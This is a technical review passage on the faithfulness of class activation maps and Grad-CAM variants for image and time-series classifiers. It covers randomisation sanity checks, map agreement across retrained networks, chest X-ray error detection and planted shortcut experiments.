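Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, compared maps from two versions of VGG-16, one with 22.0% accuracy without further training on the task and one with 90.1% after it. They used their own method, Score-CAM, which weights each channel by the score the network gives when that channel masks the image. The more accurate network's map was more focused. They concluded that maps can locate objects well even when classification is bad, but that noise decreases as accuracy improves. They also suggested that a map that has stopped changing may be a sign that training has converged.

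The evidence is a single figure comparing the two networks, with no measurements over a larger set of images. The less accurate network may also have had good feature maps, because the study generally used networks trained on ImageNet. In that case, the comparison would show what happens when the final layers are poor, but not when the whole network is.

#### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues had compared good and bad models more systematically a year earlier. In their weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the first layer. They did this in 17 steps for Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, comparing the heatmap after each step with the original.

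"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test in which a new network was trained on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a heatmap looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it cannot explain what connects the images to their labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its highlights changed and became more disconnected when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the gradient back to the pixels but drops negative values at each step, produced nearly the same picture however many layers had random weights. With shuffled labels, it still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare methods like Guided Backpropagation to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image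 without using a model.

The result depends on how similarity is measured. For some other methods, the ranking of positive and negative values changed almost completely once the top layers were random, but the bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the maps. Grad-CAM's maps changed when measured by rank correlation, but on a measure of visual structure they stayed as close to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did.

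*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a later objection by Yona and Greenfeld that a method can fail the weight test without generally ignoring the weights, because a particular architecture and task produce plausible pictures even with random weights. Cao and Wu's results show how this could happen. If the object is the most active part of the image both before and after randomisation, the two maps can look alike even though both are exact.

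#### The 2026 tests

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues repeated the weight test on 60 brain scans, with five sets of random weights. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's maps before and after they randomised only the final classifier. This left the network unable to classify anything but did not change its feature maps. The correlations ignore sign, so a map with high and low values swapped also counts as similar.

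| Method | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |

Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in the activations and does not use the output weights, so changing those weights cannot change its map.

LayerCAM uses only positive gradients. If the output weights are random with mean 0, their positive parts average to the same positive number for every channel. The map is then close to the unweighted sum of all channels, which is high wherever the channels are generally active. This probably explains why LayerCAM's maps barely changed. Grad-CAM++ also favours positive gradients and had the third-highest correlation.

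LayerCAM's map hardly depends on the classifier, but it was better than HiResCAM's at finding tumours. The highest point of LayerCAM's map was inside the tumour in 30.7% of scans, compared with 25.4% for HiResCAM. Someone choosing a method by localisation alone would have preferred LayerCAM, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues call its localisation score weak evidence of explanatory quality.

Grad-CAM behaved similarly in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of models that classify crop diseases. On 40 images, the correlation between its new and original maps was 0.39 when only the classifier was random and 0.18 when the whole network was random. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, the correlation was still 0.75 with a random classifier.

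These tests can rule out a method whose maps do not depend on what the model learned, but they do not establish how accurate the model must be. A method can also pass them without being faithful, as Grad-CAM's failures in networks without pooling show.

### Worse classification with better localisation

The GoogLeNet results of Zhou and colleagues are evidence that a more accurate model does not always have a more useful map. GoogLeNet-GAP classified slightly worse than the original GoogLeNet but localised better. Its localisation error was 3.7 percentage points lower with one guess and 6.3 points lower with five.

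These figures understate the difference between the maps, because a good box counts only if the class is also right. We can remove this effect by dividing the share of images with both the right class and a good box by the share with the right class.

| Network | Grid | Right class | Right class and good box | Good box when the class is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 7 by 7 | 68.1% | 39.9% | 59% |
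| VGGnet-GAP | 14 by 14 | 66.6% | 42.8% | 64% |
| GoogLeNet-GAP | 14 by 14 | 65.0% | 43.6% | 67% |
| AlexNet-GAP | 13 by 13 | 48.9% | 32.8% | 67% |

AlexNet-GAP was far less accurate than GoogLeNet-GAP, but its boxes were equally good when it predicted the right class. The images it classified correctly may have been easier ones, with larger or clearer objects, so its maps are not necessarily as good in general. Still, the most accurate of the four networks had the worst boxes, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its coarse grid. At this level of accuracy, grid resolution seems to affect the boxes more than a few points of classification error do.

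All of these networks are far more accurate than chance. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, and even AlexNet-GAP was right almost half the time. The comparison therefore does not contradict the poor dCAM results for networks close to chance level.

### How accurate is enough?

Boniol and colleagues give no minimum accuracy. The 70% mark in their results applies to the link between accuracy and correctly classified orders, in artificial data with two equally common classes. It would not make sense as a general threshold, because 70% accuracy is poor when there are two classes that are easy to tell apart, but excellent for some problems with 1,000 classes.

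A better starting point is the accuracy of a model that ignores the input and always chooses the most common class. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020) tested networks on 100 heartbeats, 64 of which belonged to one class, so a model could reach 64% without learning anything about heartbeats. With 100 test examples, chance alone would typically move a measured accuracy in this range by about five percentage points.

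Small test sets make even perfect accuracy less convincing. In their study of surgeons, Boniol and colleagues used dCAM to find the gestures and sensors that distinguish novices. The network made no errors in ten random splits of the data, but with only 39 recordings, each split held back about eight for testing. They also used those eight to decide when to stop training.

Accuracy should be measured for each class, because each class has its own output weights and its own map. The heartbeat networks recognised 91% of normal heartbeats but only 74% of those from heart attacks. The overall accuracy of about 85% doesn't show that the networks did worse on heart attacks, the class a doctor would most want explained.

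#### Agreement between retrained models

Wickstrøm and colleagues also measured whether networks trained from different random starting weights highlight the same time steps. The networks have the CAM architecture, and each map has one value per time step. For each pair of networks, they took the five time steps with the highest values on each map and recorded what share the two maps had in common.

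The experiment used ten networks trained on the heartbeats and ten trained on an easier artificial dataset, where a spike pointed up in one class and down in the other. The comparison was repeated with ensembles, each of which averages the rescaled maps of ten networks.

| | Artificial spikes | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, single networks | 80% | 57% |
| Agreement, ensembles of ten | 93% | 82% |
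| Expected from random choices | 2% | 5% |

The networks agreed less on the heartbeats, where they were also less accurate, although the two datasets differ in other ways. CAM still describes each network exactly, but the networks learned to use different parts of the series. Some of the disagreement may also come from clipping and rescaling, or from weight shifts that leave the probabilities unchanged. A single network's map is therefore an unreliable guide to which part of a heartbeat indicates a heart attack.

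Wickstrøm and colleagues use the disagreement to filter the average map. They compute the standard deviation across the ten maps at each time step and set the average map to zero wherever the standard deviation is above its own mean. In one heartbeat from a heart attack, this removed two of the average map's three highlighted regions and left a steep early rise that doctors also associate with heart attacks.

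Patterns across a whole dataset can be more stable than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that heatmaps can vary with the random training seed. Its statistics, which correlate the importance of image regions between models over a dataset, changed little between seeds. When Williamson and colleagues retrained a DenseNet-201 with five seeds, the ranking of heatmap methods by how much their maps differ between classes also stayed the same.

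Agreement between retrained networks is a limited check, because their maps may all follow general activity or the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. Cao and Wu's untrained networks produced similar pictures from different sets of random weights, because the sum of their channels followed the texture of the image. To test for general activity, a user can keep the feature maps, replace the output weights with several random sets and draw the maps again. If many of the new maps resemble the original or its negative, the highlighted region is weak evidence about the class.

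## Wrong predictions, and right predictions made for the wrong reason

An accurate model still gets some inputs wrong, and it can get others right by relying on a shortcut. Its class activation maps stay exact in both cases, because the algebra does not involve the true label. A map can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong, or highlight regions outside the object when the prediction is right.

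### Which class to draw

When a network misclassifies an input, a user can draw the map for the class it chose, the map for the true class, or the difference between them.

Suppose the photograph in the dog and cat example shows a cat, so the network's choice of "dog" is wrong. The map for "dog" peaks at the top left. The map for "cat" has a negative value there, but the usual colour scale hides it, so the heatmap shows only the evidence on the right. A reader could mistake this heatmap for the map of a correctly recognised cat.

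The difference map, "dog" minus "cat", is positive only at the top left, so the error comes from that location alone. This map best explains why the network preferred the wrong class. The map for the true class still shows whether the network found any evidence for the right answer.

When a model predicts the wrong class, that class has a higher score than the true class, so the mean of the difference map plus the difference between the two biases must be positive. Unless the difference in biases accounts for the whole gap in scores, the wrong class's map must have a higher value than the true class's map in at least one location. The two maps can still look almost the same, especially after rescaling.

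Many heatmaps show only the predicted class. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification*, for example, computes its maps from the weights of the "winning class", whether or not that class is correct. Its maps come from a two-class task, where the choice of class matters less because weight decay tends to make one class's map the negative of the other's.

*Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (2023) gives an example with more classes, in which a classifier mistook a pier for a worm fence (a zigzag fence of stacked rails). Grad-CAM highlighted the area that led to the wrong answer, while another kind of heatmap highlighted the area the classifier should have used to recognise the pier.

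### Two species on one patch of bark

In *BarkNet-Lite*, Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to identify 20 kinds of tree in Bangladesh from photographs of their bark. In the training run they analysed, the network misclassified 88 of 2,149 test photographs, an accuracy of 95.9%. Its most common mistake was labelling lychee bark as mast tree bark. Both can be smooth and dark grey-brown.

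For misclassified photographs, the Grad-CAM maps of the true and the predicted species highlighted the same patch of bark. Across the 88 errors, the network gave the predicted species a mean probability of 0.55 and the true species 0.20. In 22 of them, the true species got more than 0.30. Ali and colleagues conclude that the network found the right region but failed to tell the species apart.

The probabilities support this conclusion, since 0.20 is four times an even share among 20 species. The maps are weaker evidence. The claim about the same patch is based on example pictures, and a 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to separate one crack in the bark from the next. The maps also come from the part of the network that analyses texture, so they leave out the colour features that the network adds just before pooling and would not show a confusion over colour. The network uses both average and max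 pooling, followed by an extra non-linear layer, so its Grad-CAM maps are not exact.

A difference map would be more informative here, but outside a test nobody knows the true class. The runner-up is a reasonable substitute. The correct species was among the network's top two for 98.9% of the photographs, so it was the runner-up in about 64 of the 88 errors. A user who compared the top two species would therefore have had the right pair in about three-quarters of the errors.

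### Can a map warn that a prediction is wrong?

Many people hope to spot a wrong prediction by seeing its heatmap highlight the wrong place. The LITE paper gives slight evidence that wrong predictions have different maps. It compares two recordings of patients doing the same rehabilitation exercise. The network classified both as well performed, but an expert had scored one as poor, and the map for that recording had weaker colours.

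*Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* attributes this to using the winning class's weights instead of the true class's. But both maps use the weights for "well performed", so the choice of weights alone cannot explain the difference. The maps are also rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If each map has its own scale, weaker colours in one mean only that more of its time steps are near its own lowest value. Two recordings are also too few to establish a pattern.

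#### Three sites and 303,768 decisions

Chapagai and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One was the DenseNet-121 described earlier, which has the CAM architecture, and the other was a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with a class token. They then tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

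Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about one X-ray and one of up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. A network "flagged" a finding if it scored the finding above a threshold chosen on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a reliable warning would have been valuable.

To measure whether a map looked plausible, Chapagai and colleagues defined its *anatomical enrichment*:

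*E* = (share of the map's positive values inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

Software outlined the lungs and heart in each X-ray, and the chest region was the area around them. Enrichment is the fraction of the map's highlight inside this region divided by the fraction of the image the region covers. If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the highlight, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A uniform map has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the region's size accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

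The DenseNet's maps concentrated on the chest at every site, with typical enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were close to uniform.

#### Enrichment against confidence

If plausible maps accompany correct predictions, correct flags should have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The first two rows of scores in the table give the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The confidence margin is the distance between the network's output and the threshold. All the numbers are for the DenseNet.

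| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Ranking by enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Ranking by confidence margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change from adding enrichment to confidence | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was useless at the first two sites. In Hanoi it was somewhat informative, but less so than the margin. For the transformer, it stayed between 0.522 and 0.536 at every site.

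The last row comes from an error detector that Chapagai and colleagues fitted on half of the NIH test patients. It combined the margin with a check of whether the network gave similar answers for an X-ray and its mirror image. They then tested whether adding enrichment improved the detector. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

Adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right. Refitting the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the direction of the relation but gave no clear improvement for flags.

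In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of the DenseNet's flags reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50%. At the NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment slightly increased the share.

The DenseNet's maps were more concentrated on the chest when it missed a finding than when it correctly reported none. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these misses as near misses, where the evidence was strong but fell short of the threshold. The margin already captures this. Refitting with local labels improved the detection of missed findings by up to 0.052, but they think such labels are better used to choose new thresholds. With the NIH threshold, the DenseNet detected less than 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, although it still ranked those X-rays fairly well.

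#### Why the relation reversed

Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose flags for an enlarged heart are usually right and have concentrated maps, while flags for another finding are usually wrong and have diffuse ones. Enrichment would then separate right from wrong flags overall without helping a doctor judge any one flag for an enlarged heart. When Chapagai and colleagues looked within single findings, the DenseNet's enrichment did better than chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, while the margin did so in 14.

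The labels also differ. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, and some flags counted as wrong there may be real findings missing from the labels. Panels of radiologists labelled the X-rays from the other two sites.

The reversal does not seem unique to Grad-CAM. For the DenseNet, two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, also went from chance level or below at the NIH to above chance in Hanoi. LIME measures how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden, and SHAP compares the image with a set of background images.

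#### A rearrangement of the score

Chapagai and colleagues argue against treating the map as an independent check on the class score, because in the CAM architecture both come from the same feature maps and weights. They call the map a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence in the score. A confident false positive requires strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive.

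Even so, they do not call enrichment redundant. The score determines the map's total but not its pattern. For example, the maps (4, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 4, 0, 1) have the same mean, so they give the same score, but their evidence is in different places. Enrichment measures where the evidence is, and for flagged findings it was almost uncorrelated with the margin. It could have revealed errors that the margin missed, but in these data it did not.

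This result applies to one rather coarse measure, enrichment, which can be the same whether a map highlights the diseased lung or the wrong one. There is some sign that more precise location matters. At Stanford, the peak of the DenseNet's map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 54% of all outlined findings, but for 69% of those that the network flagged. Using the peak's location to warn of a wrong prediction would require knowing where the disease is, which is what a hospital wants the network to help find.

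The study has other limits. Some findings were rare, with only 10 lung lesions and 16 collapsed lungs at Stanford. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps are not exact, and Chapagai and colleagues did not try explanation methods designed for transformers. They did not study how radiologists use the maps, and radiologists might notice something that enrichment does not measure. But the results are a good reason not to treat a highlight on the chest as reassurance.

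### High accuracy from a shortcut

A model can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. As with the hospital marker, test accuracy does not reveal this if the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) built datasets to study this problem in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospital collections, one Spanish and one American. In one version, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts in the training data came from the Spanish collection, and the proportions were reversed in the test data. The network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one with probability 0.70, compared with 0.93 when the disease was equally common in both collections. A test with the same imbalance as the training data would have hidden the problem.

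The network in the bark study may have used a less visible shortcut, recognising individual trees instead of species. Ali and colleagues took 10 to 40 photographs of each tree and split the photographs at random, so the same trunk can appear in both the training and the test data. They acknowledge that accuracy on new trees is probably lower. Their maps highlighted trunks instead of leaves or sky, which is evidence against a different shortcut, recognising the background where a tree grows. But the maps cannot show whether the network recognised individual trees, because the features that identify a tree and those that identify its species are both on the bark.

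### Why overlap with the object cannot grade an explanation

Halliwell and Lecue (2020), in *Trustworthy Convolutional Neural Networks*, sort heatmaps into four cases by whether the prediction is right and whether the map covers the object. They call a map "inaccurate" if it highlights something other than the object, and take this as a sign that the network has learned poor weights.

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin object to judging explanations this way. They argue that an explanation should show what the model used. The map should highlight the tracks if a network recognises trains by their tracks, and the water if it recognises boats by the water.

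Scoring the map by its overlap with the object assumes that the network used the object, but people use explanations partly to find out whether it did. If the network relied on a shortcut, an unfaithful map that happened to cover the object would score higher than a faithful one. Human annotators cannot provide the correct map either, because they don't know which locations the network used, which is what the map is meant to show. Asking people which of two maps looks better has the same flaw.

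Draelos and Carin conclude that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful. This is slightly too strong, because experiments can also provide evidence. For example, tests on the network that could not use the bottom of the image showed that seven methods were unfaithful, without using any object outlines. Measuring how well a map overlaps an object cannot replace such tests.

Once we know a method is faithful, we can use its overlap with the objects to evaluate the *model*. Draelos and Carin do this with their own networks, for which HiResCAM is exact. HiResCAM's overlap with the objects was low, about 29%, and they infer that the networks relied partly on backgrounds and other objects.

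That inference needs some care, because a network that recognises birds by their heads would also score badly, even though all its evidence is on the bird. The share of the map's positive values inside the outline would separate the two cases better, although a coarse grid and wide receptive fields make that measure imprecise too.

A map that highlights areas outside the object can therefore reveal a bad model, as Halliwell and Lecue argue, but only if the map is faithful to the model. They used Grad-CAM on VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, so the misplaced highlighting could come from Grad-CAM rather than the model. They mention this possibility but set it aside.

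They also added a training penalty meant to improve the maps. In their experiments, the penalty depended only on each map's average brightness, not on where the object was. They then asked 29 people which network's map best highlighted the true class. The new network both classified the image correctly and had the preferred map for 44% of images, compared with 18% for the original. These figures partly reflect people's preferences and don't show whether the maps were faithful.

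### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can get closer to knowing what a model used by planting a shortcut in its training data. If accuracy falls sharply when they remove the shortcut, the model must have relied on it. They can then check whether the map highlights the shortcut.

#### A marker in the corner

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a simple version. It adds a white 5-by-5-pixel marker to the top left corner of every training image of a car and leaves the images of cats unmarked. A network trained on these images did better than an ordinary one when the test images had the marker, but its accuracy collapsed without the marker.

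On marked test images, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell on the marker. For a network trained without the marker, it rarely fell in the marker's corner. Grad-CAM can therefore reveal a small, fixed shortcut that is visible in the image.

On unmarked images, the highest point was still in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a map of pixel gradients. *Introduction to Computer Vision* takes this as a sign that the network still relied on the corner. That could be right, because a network that classifies images by checking one corner may have learned to treat an empty corner as evidence for "cat". But a map that always peaked in the same place would give the same result. Setting that location to zero and checking whether the score changes would help test whether the network relied on it.

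#### A missing cue

Bacha and George (2025) got a different result in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. On test images, which had no square, the network often classified sheep as cows. For one of these misclassified images, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which gave no hint that the red square was involved.

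This can happen even when the map is exact. Suppose the red square adds 3 to the score for "sheep", and the animal's body adds 0.5 to "sheep" and 1 to "cow". With the square, "sheep" wins by 3.5 to 1. Without it, "cow" wins by 1 to 0.5. In the image without the square, all the evidence comes from the animal, so the maps for both classes highlight the animal, and so does their difference. The network made the mistake because the square was missing, but the maps show only contributions from what is in the image.

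The two experiments are compatible. An absent cue can appear on the map if some channel responds to its absence, as a channel for empty corners would, but not if its absence only makes the channels that detect it fall to zero.

Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training data instead. They measured how similarly each training image and the test image would change the network's weights. Then, in the most influential training images, they found the pixels that contributed most to this similarity. These images showed sheep with the red square, and the square contributed most.

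They write that finding such a shortcut requires a method that examines the training data in this way. The marker experiment suggests that drawing ordinary maps for correctly classified training images, which is easier, might also work. Those images contain the shortcut, so a faithful map can show it. Looking only at errors on clean images would miss it.

#### A shortcut without a location

Some shortcuts have no particular location. For example, X-rays from two hospitals may differ slightly in contrast or sharpness across the whole image, including the lungs. A map that highlights the lungs would then be faithful, but it would not show whether the network had responded to disease or to the scanner.

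Viviano and colleagues tested the common belief that networks with good maps also perform well on new data. They first used artificial images containing one or two crosses. In the training images, the position of a small box in the corner indicated the correct answer, and in the test images the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary ResNet-18 relied on the box and ranked every test image the wrong way round. They then trained other networks in ways that discouraged the use of anything outside the relevant region. On these images, networks whose maps covered the crosses better also did better on the test.

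The results on X-rays were different. Besides the task with enlarged hearts, the X-ray experiments included a pneumonia task in which the disease was correlated with the direction the X-ray was taken from, and this correlation was again reversed in the test. The table shows how well each network ranked sick patients above healthy ones (0.5 is chance) and how much its maps overlapped with the relevant region (1 is perfect).

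| Training method | Heart, ranking | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, ranking | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffle the pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalise internal changes when those pixels are shuffled | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise gradients outside the region | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

For pneumonia, the network with the best ranking had slightly worse maps than the ordinary network, and the network with the best maps did no better than chance. For hearts, the network with the best ranking had the maps with the lowest overlap. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor performance may not always have a location in the image, and they doubt that heatmaps can diagnose it.

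Viviano and colleagues made these maps from pixel gradients, and also tried integrated gradients and covering parts of the image. They did not use CAM, although a ResNet-18 has the right architecture for it. An exact map might have matched the networks' evidence more closely, but it could not have located a shortcut that had no location. The maps were still of some use, because when averaged over 500 X-rays, those of the ordinary network showed more reliance on the shoulders when the disease was correlated with the hospital. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small datasets with extreme differences between training and test data.

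### Training a network to have better maps

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, use class activation maps to detect and discourage shortcuts in models trained on datasets where some classes have few images. If all the photographs of a rare class have similar backgrounds, the background becomes an easy shortcut. In one example, the map for the rare class "speedboat" highlighted the ocean instead of the boat.

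To see how common this was, Wan and colleagues trained one network on a balanced dataset with 100 classes and another on a version with few images of some classes. The two networks' maps of the same image were very similar for common classes but much less similar for rare ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the second network relies more on shortcuts for rare classes. But its maps may also differ because it has not learned those classes well, and the balanced network could be using shortcuts too.

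For each training image of a rare class, their remedy combines the maps of the common classes that the network scores highest and trains the rare class's map to resemble the result. They report higher accuracy on several benchmarks.

In the CAM architecture, changing the map changes where in the last feature maps the evidence lies. But with a wide receptive field, a location over the boat may still respond to the water around it. A map on the boat is also less convincing evidence that the network uses the boat once the network has been trained to put the map there. Photographs of speedboats on trailers would be a better test of whether the network still relies on the water.
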